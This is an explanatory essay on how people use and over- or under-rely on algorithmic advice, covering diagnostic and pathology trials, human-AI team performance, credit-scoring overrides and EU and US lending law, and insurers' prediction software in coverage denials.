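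Because the trial gave both groups the same cases and randomly assigned which advice each physician received, it comes close to measuring the influence of advice as defined earlier. It probably understates that influence, because the averages cover all six cases and the advice differed in only three. If the whole adjusted gap in reasoning scores arose in those three, the loss there was about 28 points. Some physicians may also have avoided the errors because they didn't consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group did.

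The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have with none. It had no untrained group either, so the course may have helped somewhat, though it clearly did not make the physicians immune to flawed advice. An adviser that is wrong in half of all cases also gives its users unusually good reason to be suspicious. The attention account would predict more trust and less checking in a clinic where ChatGPT had been right all week. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested whether warning cues help.

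### Anchoring on a number

Many outputs are numbers, and a person can move part of the way towards a number. Anchoring is the pull of a figure on the estimates that people make after seeing it, whether or not the figure is any good. One common way to measure it is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a pathologist thinks 20 percent of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. If the software then estimates 40 percent and she settles on 30, she has given its advice a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she stayed at 20, and 1 if she moved to 40.

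Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, gave this task to 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. They first estimated the tumour share in 20 images on their own. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again, this time with estimates from working software. The software was highly accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

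The software's estimates reduced the participants' mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In a statistical model of the participants' final estimates, their own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the software's had 0.44. Under the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Weights around one half seem reasonable for advice that is about as good as one's own opinion. But the participants also moved towards the software's poor estimates, although less strongly.

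Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so in practice it matters whether an estimate is above or below that threshold. Wrong advice led participants to switch from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side 38 times, and right advice led them to switch from the wrong side to the right side 29 times. Slightly more of these yes-or-no judgements therefore changed for the worse than for the better, even though the estimates became more accurate on average. This is possible because an estimate can move closer to the true share and still cross the threshold. If the true share is 27 percent, a pathologist who changes her estimate from 40 to 24 percent cuts her error from 13 points to 3 but ends up on the wrong side.

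Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at about 7 percent, or 38 of all 560 decisions made with the software. This understates the chance that a pathologist will give in to wrong advice, which is 38 divided by the much smaller number of cases in which the pathologist had been right and the software wrong. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent (19 with the countdown and 19 without), but it raised the average error in them from 19.4 to 27.8 points. With so few cases, that increase is only suggestive.

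The study probably overstates the software's influence. No group repeated the task without help, and pathologists who see the same image twice, two weeks apart, will give somewhat different answers, so some of the 38 reversals and 29 corrections may be ordinary inconsistency. The weight of 0.44 may also be too high. Because the software's estimates track the truth to some extent, they would partly predict a pathologist's second estimate even if she never looked at them. Randomly assigning pathologists different software estimates for the same image would solve both problems.

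Experienced participants shifted their judgements less towards the software's advice. Participants who felt more confident when they used the software shifted more, so a confident user has not necessarily checked the advice.

### Clinicians who ignore good advice

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed four experiments in which clinicians diagnosed a case, saw advice and diagnosed it again. They found nearly the opposite of what worries about automation bias can suggest, that people will follow almost anything on a screen. They give the total as 330 clinicians, although the groups they describe add up to 314: 274 who judged endoscopy videos, 12 radiologists who read knee MRI scans, 21 medical professionals who read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heartbeat) and 7 orthopaedists who read X-rays of the spine.

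Campagner and colleagues calculate two odds ratios. Their automation bias score compares how often clinicians abandoned a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept their answer. Their self-anchoring score compares how often clinicians kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they switched. A score well above 1 indicates a problem. Across all four experiments, the automation bias score was 0.19 and the self-anchoring score was 2.00.

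Because disagreements of this kind made up a small part of all decisions, these scores convert roughly into the two measures of reliance. Clinicians who were right kept their answer despite wrong advice more than four times in five, but those who were wrong accepted correct advice only about one time in three. In the MRI experiment, where self-anchoring scored 6.94 and automation bias 0.02, radiologists who were wrong accepted correct advice only about one time in eight.

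The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the advice 71 percent of the time, but nearly all of those diagnoses had matched it before the radiologists saw it. They changed their minds in only about 6 percent of cases.

The order of events may explain much of the contrast with Qazi and colleagues' physicians. Someone who has just entered a diagnosis has a view to defend, whereas the physicians in Pakistan could read ChatGPT's suggestion before forming one. In three of the four experiments, the clinicians were also using simulated systems, which they had not used for long and perhaps had little reason to trust. But people reject good advice outside such experiments too, as nurses with alert fatigue do. Romeo and Conti note that failures, especially the first, can badly damage trust in a system. Someone may therefore abandon a tool after one memorable mistake, even though she makes more mistakes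 without it.

Over-reliance and under-reliance are hard to correct at the same time. A hospital that warns its doctors about automation bias may reduce the number who follow wrong advice, but if the warning simply makes them more suspicious, they will also reject more good advice.

### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Developers often add an explanation, such as a list of the facts that raised an applicant's score or coloured patches over part of a scan, in the hope that users will reject bad advice and accept good advice. The evidence that this works is mixed, and some of it suggests that explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive.

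In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) recruited 200 people online to judge whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Each person judged twelve cars with the help of a model. The model was 98 percent accurate, but the researchers tampered with its inputs until it was wrong half the time. They randomly chose 102 participants to see an explanation of how the car's features had affected the model's answer, and gave the other 98 no explanation.

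Participants who were given explanations found the model more transparent. By itself, perceived transparency was associated with fewer switches from a right answer to wrong advice. But participants who found the model transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and participants with those attitudes followed wrong advice more often. The indirect effect through these attitudes (0.43 in the researchers' model) outweighed the direct benefit (−0.26). Neither attitude was clearly linked to switching to correct advice.

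This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. Explanations were assigned at random, but whether participants found the model transparent, trusted it or held it responsible was not, so people who trust machines in general could have produced the same pattern. The correlation between receiving an explanation and following wrong advice was only about 0.1, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. The participants also had little at stake when judging the cars, and the model was wrong half of the time, which is true of few real tools.

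Campagner and colleagues found something similar among professionals, though not in every experiment. In the MRI experiment, half of the scans came with coloured maps of the areas that most influenced the AI's answer. When specialists agreed with the advice, they were wrong 15 percent of the time with the maps and 7 percent without. For the more specialised radiologists, the figures were 10 and 7 percent. But in the ECG experiment, novices and weaker performers made fewer such errors when they had written explanations, even though the researchers had made 40 percent of the explanations incorrect or not fully relevant.

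The reviews found mixed results. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which explanations or other changes to the system improved reliance, five in which they made it worse and six with no clear effect. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make users more accepting of a system but are often not enough to make users' decisions more accurate.

Some of this inconsistency may come from lumping very different explanations together. An explanation is most likely to help when it gives the user something to check. If a loan officer reads that a stated income of 18,000 lowered the applicant's score, and the payslip in the file shows 81,000, she has caught an error she might otherwise have missed. But if she reads that "credit behaviour" contributed 14 points, she has nothing to compare it with.

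### When the pair beats the better of the two

A hospital testing a decision aid usually asks whether its doctors do better with the aid than without it. A harder test is whether a doctor and the aid together do better than either does alone.

The loan officer from the worked example shows how different the two tests are. Compared with the system alone, she adds a correct decision whenever she keeps a right answer against wrong advice, and removes one whenever she rejects right advice. In the original example, she kept a right answer against wrong advice 12 times and rejected right advice 10 times, so the pair made 2 more correct decisions than the system alone. The table adds the weaker system and a stronger one that misleads her in only 5 cases, with her habits unchanged.

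| System | Advice could correct her | Advice could mislead her | Pair against officer alone | Pair against system alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 cases | 20 cases | +22 | +2 |
| Weaker | 40 cases | 60 cases | +6 | +26 |
| Stronger | 40 cases | 5 cases | +28 | −7 |

The stronger system improves the officer's results the most. A trial comparing officers with and without it would show an improvement, but the bank would have made 7 fewer mistakes by letting the system decide alone.

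The pair can beat both of its members only if the person follows right advice more readily than wrong advice. Suppose the officer can't tell them apart and switches in the same share *s* of disagreements, whichever side is right. Her gain over deciding alone is then *s* × (a − b), and the pair's gain over the system is (1 − *s*) × (b − a). If one of these is positive the other can't be, so the pair ends up somewhere between the officer and the system. To do better than both, she has to hold information that the system lacks and know when to use it. For example, she may know that an applicant's missed payments date from a stay in hospital. That helps only if she overrides the system for this applicant without also overriding it for everybody with a sad story. (Numerical estimates are a partial exception. The average of two estimates can beat both of them without any such skill, because errors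 in opposite directions cancel out, and this may be part of the reason why the pathologists improved.)

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of the earlier evidence, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed signs of a gain. The combination tended to outperform both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

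In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Seeing the history improved the radiologists' assessments, but seeing the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

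Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own opinions. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, even though the predictions and their own opinions were based on the same image. If a radiologist and the software both flag the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate signs of disease. The radiologists had information that the AI lacked, but they combined it poorly with the AI's predictions.

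Two of the experiments that Campagner and colleagues analysed allow the same comparison. Clinicians reading ECGs were right 56 percent of the time on their own, and the AI was right 70 percent of the time. Based on the reported improvement, the clinicians were right about 67 percent of the time with advice, a large gain but still slightly below the AI alone. Radiologists reading knee scans started at 79 percent against the AI's 80, and advice barely changed their results. There was room for a much larger gain. If the radiologists' mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right on about 96 percent of the scans.

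Trials of language models have produced a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to a language model in late 2023. According to the trade outlet HCPLive, the model did not improve the physicians' accuracy. The model alone, however, scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. In a later trial, 92 physicians decided how to manage the patients in five complex cases, and NEJM Clinician reports that those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with conventional resources. That is encouraging, but outperforming physicians with conventional resources is an easier test than outperforming the model alone.

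GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and the systems in the 2026 analyses were mostly simulations or small image models, so their results are a poor guide to how much a doctor would gain from a much stronger system. The table above suggests, though, that as a system makes fewer mistakes, a doctor has fewer chances to improve on it, and the harm from rejecting its good recommendations grows relative to the benefit of correcting its bad ones. Unless she becomes more selective about when to override the system, the pair is likely to fall further behind the system alone.

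Breast screening is a more hopeful example. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, the software found 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed, and the radiologists found 23 that the software had missed. The software and the radiologists examined the same images, so the benefit came from making different mistakes rather than from having different information. Each reader could raise a concern separately, and a meeting then settled disagreements, so the design did not depend on one radiologist weighing the software's opinion against her own. This takes more staff time than having a single doctor use the software, but it avoids several of the problems in the experiments above.

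### The case for letting the system decide

If a system does better alone than with a person's help, the obvious response is to remove the person from those decisions. Agarwal and colleagues came close to recommending this. They concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to use predictions properly, it is best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. The previous section described the same routing, but there the reason was the cost of review rather than accuracy. This routing would also give radiologists more time for the cases where they are better than the software.

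If a hospital requires a doctor's approval and that step adds errors, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis they would otherwise have avoided. The hospital would need a good reason to accept that, and the comfort of knowing a human was involved seems too weak.

But it is difficult to show that a system is better alone. A system that is better on average can still be worse for some group of patients, and the average describes past cases, which may differ from next year's. The comparison also depends on the label, the outcome the model is trained to predict, since a model can predict default very accurately and still take no account of the harm of refusing a loan. A system can also fail everywhere at once. A loan officer having a bad day mishandles a few dozen files, whereas a faulty update could affect every application the bank receives until somebody notices. If the bank's officers no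 longer regularly decide cases themselves, it may also lack people with the skill to notice.

The case is therefore strongest where an organisation quickly learns the true outcome of nearly every decision. A bank that blocks card payments automatically is in a fairly good position, because customers' complaints reveal both the legitimate payments it blocked and the fraudulent ones it let through. A lender is in a much worse position, because it can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It therefore can't fully test the claim that its model makes better decisions than its staff.

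## Lending: how a credit score becomes a refusal

Lenders used scores long before they used machine learning. In 1997, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, wrote in *Credit Scoring Models* that the first scoring models were developed more than 50 years earlier. The OCC withdrew this guidance in April 2026, but it remains an unusually clear account of how lenders combine a score, a cutoff and an employee's judgement.

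### One application, step by step

Suppose a man applies to a bank for a loan of 9,000 to buy a car. The bank requests his record from a credit agency, a company that gathers information from many lenders about people's debts and payment histories. The bank's model calculates a score of 204 from this record and his application. On this scale a higher number means a lower risk of default, unlike the probabilities in earlier examples.

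The bank's software first applies policy rules, such as a ban on lending to anyone who went bankrupt in the past two years. A rule like that can end an application whatever its score. The software then refuses applicants who score below 190, approves those above 210, and sends everyone in between to an underwriter, an employee who assesses the risk of a loan. (The OCC uses the same band as an example.)

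| Step | What happens to him | Who has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Credit record | The agency reports his debts and a missed payment | The agency, and the lenders that report to it |
| Score | The model gives him 204 | The model's developer |
| Policy rules | He has no recent bankruptcy, so he passes | The bank's credit managers |
| Cutoffs | He falls between 190 and 210 | The same managers |
| Automatic answer | None, though applicants outside the band get theirs here | Nobody, by this point |
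| Review | An underwriter reads his file and may call him | The underwriter |
| Override | She departs from the cutoff and writes down why | The underwriter, within limits that managers set |
| Notice | A letter tells him the result and, if she refuses him, the reasons | Whoever wrote the list of standard reasons |

The underwriter sees this man's file only because he scored inside the band. If her managers raise the lower cutoff from 190 to 205, the software will refuse him instead.

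A bank might raise its cutoff because the same score has come to mean a higher risk. In an example the OCC gives, a score of 200 once meant 60 good accounts for every bad one, and later meant only 30. The share of bad accounts at that score has doubled, from 1.6 to 3.2 percent, although nobody has changed the model or the cutoff. It may take 18 to 24 months to tell how good new loans are, so the bank could lend at the higher risk for a long time without knowing it. The OCC calls moving the cutoff the easiest remedy, but the bank then refuses everyone just under the new cutoff, including people whose circumstances an underwriter would have understood.

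### Overrides and how to count them

The OCC sorted overrides by their reasons. A policy override follows a special rule that managers have made for certain applications. An informational override is based on a fact the model doesn't have, such as the applicant's large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override is based on what the OCC calls "gut feeling". If underwriters record which kind they are making, the bank can later check how each kind of loan turned out. It may well find that the informational overrides improved its lending decisions and the intuitive ones did not.

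Written reasons also help examiners check for discrimination. The OCC reasoned that when a decision depends only on the score, two applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so giving them different answers is not unequal treatment. (The score itself can still disadvantage a group unfairly, which the OCC treated as a separate problem.) But underwriters who can make exceptions can make them for some people and not for others. OCC examiners might therefore compare white applicants whom a bank had approved despite low scores with black applicants whom it had refused at about the same scores. An examiner can verify a written reason such as "large deposits", but not one such as "seemed reliable".

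Banks can easily make their override rates look low. The OCC defined the low-side override rate as the share of applicants below the cutoff whom the bank approved, and the high-side rate as the share above it whom the bank refused. Some banks left the middle band of scores out of both. Suppose 700 applicants score below 190 and underwriters approve 14 of them. Another 300 fall in the band, and underwriters approve 150. Without the band, the low-side rate is 14 out of 700, or 2 percent. The OCC wanted banks to measure from the top of the band, which gives 164 out of 1,000, or 16.4 percent. The second figure is more useful because underwriters make most of their decisions in the band.

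### What loan officers add, and what they cost

*Rise of the Machines* (2024) describes a randomised experiment in car lending that compared human underwriters with an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had default rates 6.8 percent lower. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on risky and complicated ones. This counts against letting software decide the easy applications and giving people the difficult ones, as some banks do.

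The experiment tested people against an algorithm, though, so it doesn't show what people can add to an algorithm's advice. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) came closer to answering that question by studying 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The firms all subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicted which customers would pay late and recommended a credit line for each. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half a slider, set at the recommended amount, which they could move up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer. The other half saw only the recommendation.

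Firms with the slider departed further from the recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more. All of the improvement in credit risk came from customers that were private firms with no public accounts or social media presence. The extra discretion made no clear difference for other customers. The model had apparently captured much of what a lender would once have learned through a personal relationship.

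Where several lenders were competing for the same customer, the slider increased credit risk but also sales. Some of those adjustments were probably deliberate, since the model predicted only late payment, whereas a sales manager might knowingly accept a riskier customer to win a larger order. Counting every such override as an error would overrate the model, because it leaves out sales, which also matter to the firm.

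The experiment was short, and one of the researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, describes similar results from the published version, with larger falls in late payment and bigger orders. Neither version covers consumer loans, where the lender rarely knows the borrower.

The most detailed recent evidence on small-business lending comes from a Chinese company. Loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. A regulatory cap on interest rates then stopped the company from charging risky borrowers more, so the model began to refuse so many applicants that the business could not grow as planned. The company hired new officers and gave them the final say.

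*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2025) describes the current lending process. The model analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer decides on all four and files a report.

For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit under the officers' decisions with an estimate of the profit under the AI's recommendations. On average, the officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5 percent of the money lent. But the changes raised profit in 52 percent of cases, and the middle half of the results spanned more than 6 percentage points. The average loss is small because a lot of good and bad judgement nearly cancels out.

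These officers did not simply follow the AI, which had recommended refusal for 61 percent of the loans they approved. That figure leaves out everyone the company refused, so it isn't an override rate in the OCC's sense. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, the AI recommends approving 130 and refusing 870, and officers approve 117 of the first group and 183 of the second. Of their 300 approvals, 61 percent go against the advice, but the low-side override rate is only 21 percent (183 of 870).

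Chen and colleagues also found that officers added more profit when their written comments drew on what lenders call soft information, which is hard to put into a database. Examples are the state of a borrower's supply chain, the explanation for a lawsuit, and whether relatives would help with repayment. Soft information mattered most when an officer approved a loan against the AI's advice. Officers added less profit when they had a personal connection to the borrower or to the colleague who had brought in the application. They also did worse late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues.

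Complicated applications reduced the profitability of officers' changes more than any of these, as when a borrower also had loans elsewhere or worked in an industry the officer didn't know. Tiredness had a smaller effect, which appeared at peak hours and in the half hour before dinner. In July 2024 the company began explicitly weighing defaults when it evaluated officers. After that, soft information became more valuable and personal connections less damaging, but complexity and tiredness did more harm, perhaps because officers were trying to consider more things at once.

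The study covers only approved loans, so it omits good customers whom officers turned away against the AI's advice. The AI's profit is hypothetical, and for loans it would have refused, the figure depends on what the company would otherwise have done with the money. Officers may also write fuller comments about applicants who were better risks to begin with. Still, the pattern fits the slider experiment, where people helped mainly when they had information the model lacked.

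A newer field experiment suggests that lenders can encourage useful disagreement with an AI. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes loan officers who made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations rather than accept them automatically. The article says only that pushing back helped in some cases. That is encouraging, because a general warning can also make people reject good advice. But a lender would want to know which cases those were before telling its staff to disagree more.

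### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In Germany, a dispute over a woman's refused loan led the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to rule on who makes a credit decision. According to the judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused the woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

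The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

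The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. As for the effect on the applicant, the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led to refusal of a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that produces it is already making the decision.

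The court's main worry was a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant, OQ, no explanation. The bank might owe her one, but it generally could not give it because it didn't know how the agency had arrived at the score, so she would get no explanation from either company.

The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided such an exception. That court already had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

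Much of the CJEU's ruling depends on the phrase "in almost all cases", but the court did not gather evidence for it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. Strictly, the phrase describes how often low scores and refusals occur together, not how much the scores influence the refusals. The Wiesbaden court also said that the score normally determines whether and how a lender contracts with someone, which is a plausible claim about influence. But that was a general account of lenders, and the next case may involve one that works differently.

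*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, notes that the ruling extended Article 22 to companies that only generate a score. The practical objection is that such a company can't see how the score is used afterwards. One bank may refuse every applicant below a fixed score, while another treats the score as one input among fifty. Under the CJEU's test, the agency has made a decision about the first bank's applicant but perhaps not about the second's, though it did the same thing for both. A bank could also make the agency a decision-maker by changing its cutoff without telling anyone.

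An agency might raise this objection, and it is fair, but I don't think it is decisive, because the agency could ask its customers how they use its scores and write limits into their contracts. It can do this more easily than an applicant can find out how the two companies divided the work. The ruling's weaker point is that it doesn't put a number on "strongly". A lender that refuses 95 percent of low scorers presumably draws strongly on the score, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 60 percent does.

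### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the applicant may learn

Fourteen months later the CJEU ruled on how much an applicant may find out. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, an Austrian court had already found, in a final decision, that the agency broke the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The remaining dispute was over what that phrase required.

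The CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) requires the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the applicant's data to reach the result, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation is meant to let the person understand the decision and challenge it. An agency can no longer refuse to explain simply by invoking trade secrets, as SCHUFA had tried to do. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that it must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the secret against the applicant's rights.

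The borrower from the logistic regression example shows what a useful explanation could contain. She had two missed payments and spent 40 percent of her income on debt, which gave her a 35 percent chance of default. With one missed payment, z would be −1.4 and her chance of default 19.8 percent, just under a 20 percent threshold for refusal. If the lender tells her this, she knows that one wrong entry in her record could have caused the refusal, and she can check both missed payments. The formula contains the same information, but few applicants could work it out.

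EU lawmakers may loosen the prohibition. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus, to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree before the change became law. The proposal concerns when a company may automate a decision, so it would not by itself undo the ruling that a credit score can count as an automated decision.

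### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US federal law lets lenders automate credit decisions but makes them give reasons for refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the result. If it refuses, it must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that he can ask for them. It can't merely say that he fell short of the required score or its internal standards.

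Regulation B's official commentary covers lenders that use both software and underwriters, as in the car loan example. If the software refuses an applicant on his score, the lender's reasons for refusal must come from the factors in the score. If he passes that stage and an underwriter refuses him, the reasons must come from what the underwriter reviewed. If he is refused after scoring in the middle band, like the man with 204 points, the lender must give reasons from both the score and the underwriter's review.

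Finding the main reasons takes some judgement, because a model produces a total that someone has to divide among the inputs. One common method is to compare the applicant with a reference applicant. Compared with someone who has no missed payments and spends 30 percent of income on debt, the borrower with two missed payments has 1.6 added to z for missed payments and 0.2 for debts, so the letter would put missed payments first. Compared with someone who has one missed payment and no debts, she has 0.8 added for each, so neither comes first. The developer's choice of reference applicant therefore helps determine which reason comes first. A neural network involves more such choices, because the effect of one input depends on the others.

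When a refusal draws on a credit agency's report, another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to name the agency. The lender must also state that the agency did not make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. American lenders must therefore include SCHUFA's defence in their refusal letters. This tells applicants whom to ask, but it works less well when the lender relies on a score it doesn't understand, which is the gap that worried the CJEU. However, companies that sell scores commonly supply standard reasons with them.

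### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors mostly examine the model, and over time they have written less about the people who override it. In 1997 the OCC wanted banks to set maximum override rates and to track how overridden loans performed. In joint guidance, the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, treated overrides as evidence about the model, which often needed rebuilding if overrides were frequent or consistently improved results. On that view, an officer who keeps finding good borrowers among the applicants the model rejects has found a fault for the developers to fix. That makes sense if the information she used can be recorded in a database, but less sense if she learned it in a half-hour conversation.

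The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April 2026, replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC bulletin that announced it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the 1997 credit-scoring guidance. The new guidance has no passage on overrides. The closest it comes is a statement that good documentation can help a bank track "recommendations, responses, and exceptions".

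The guidance does call for "effective challenge", a critical examination of each model by independent experts with enough standing to force changes. These experts check whether the model works, not whether a particular applicant deserved a loan. The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a wrongful refusal counts mainly as a loss to the bank, much as it did in the cost formula for thresholds.

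Banks also have more freedom than before. The guidance is meant mainly for those with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, though they can still act on broken laws or unsafe practices. It excludes simple rule-based software, so a bank's policy rules and cutoffs may fall outside it even when the credit score is covered. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. A bank whose language model reads a loan file and writes "refuse" therefore has to work out its own controls. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask banks how they use such systems. Regulation B still applies, so the bank must give a refused applicant the real reasons, whichever kind of model it used.

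## Health insurance coverage: how targets and speed turn a prediction into a denial

An American bank may let software refuse a loan, as long as the bank tells the applicant why. Health insurers have less freedom, because in many states an insurer's doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Most refusals therefore carry a clinician's name. Patients have sued several large insurers over how much that clinician really decides.

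### How a request reaches a reviewer

Prior authorisation is the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment. It is routine in Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans get their Medicare benefits. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that these plans made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023, almost two per member, and denied 3.2 million requests. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, made fewer than 400,000 decisions.

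Suppose a doctor orders an MRI scan of a patient's knee. The doctor's office submits the diagnosis, a billing code for the scan and some notes, and the insurer's software compares them with the insurer's criteria. If they meet the criteria, the software approves the scan at once. Otherwise the request goes to a reviewer, often a nurse and then a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer.

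Insurers say that AI never denies care in this process. According to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, the chief financial officer of UnitedHealth Group said so to reporters in July 2026, and Cigna and Aetna have said much the same. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners accepts that this is technically true. But she replies that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". (Her company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so it has its own interest in the dispute.)

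Her point is the same one made earlier about routing. In an invented example, the software approves 800 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 200 to reviewers, who refuse 60. The insurer then tightens the criteria so that the software approves only 700. If reviewers refuse the same share of the remaining 300, they will refuse 90. The additional 100 requests are probably stronger than the original 200, so the real increase would be smaller. Still, some patients would lose coverage because the insurer changed the software, even though a person made every refusal.

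The reviewer also knows that each request on her screen has already failed a check. That is useful if the check is good, but it gives her a reason to doubt the request before she has read anything about the patient. Sutter adds that doctors can't tell what the software checks for. They can either spend time on extra detail that may not help, or send the standard paperwork and risk a delay.

Automatic approval helps many patients. Sutter's own company is working with a national insurer to process radiology requests without staff on either side, and she reports a 92 percent success rate with answers within an hour. Norman and Tahir, of KFF Health News, report that executives at nearly every major health insurer told Wall Street analysts this year that using AI to make coverage decisions would help them save money. Some of those savings could come from employing fewer people to approve routine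 requests, so the executives' statements don't prove that insurers plan to deny more.

### nH Predict: a forecast with a target attached

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and needed rehabilitation. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days, after which his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate became the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action, *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, which alleges that the company used a program called nH Predict to cut off coverage.

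The program comes from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, it compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones to estimate how many days of care the patient should need. The company told the trade outlet Becker's that the program considers a patient's cognition, mobility and ability to manage daily activities (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

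Even an accurate forecast of this kind has two limits. The first is that it is based on records of how long earlier patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay, particularly if an insurer stopped paying for some of them too soon. Michelle Mello, a co-author of a Stanford study of AI in insurance, told Norman and Tahir more generally that a model trained on data from a bad human system may replicate it, although she also found real benefits.

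The other limit is that patients vary. Four people with the same injury, age and mobility might need 12, 16, 22 and 30 days of care. Their average is 20, so a forecast of 20 days is as good as the data allow. A nurse can safely use that forecast to plan beds, but an insurer that treats the average as a maximum and stops paying on day 20 denies coverage to the two patients who still need care.

The plaintiffs allege that a target turned the forecast into something close to a decision. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal naviHealth documents show that in 2023 the company set a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. No court has made a finding on this.

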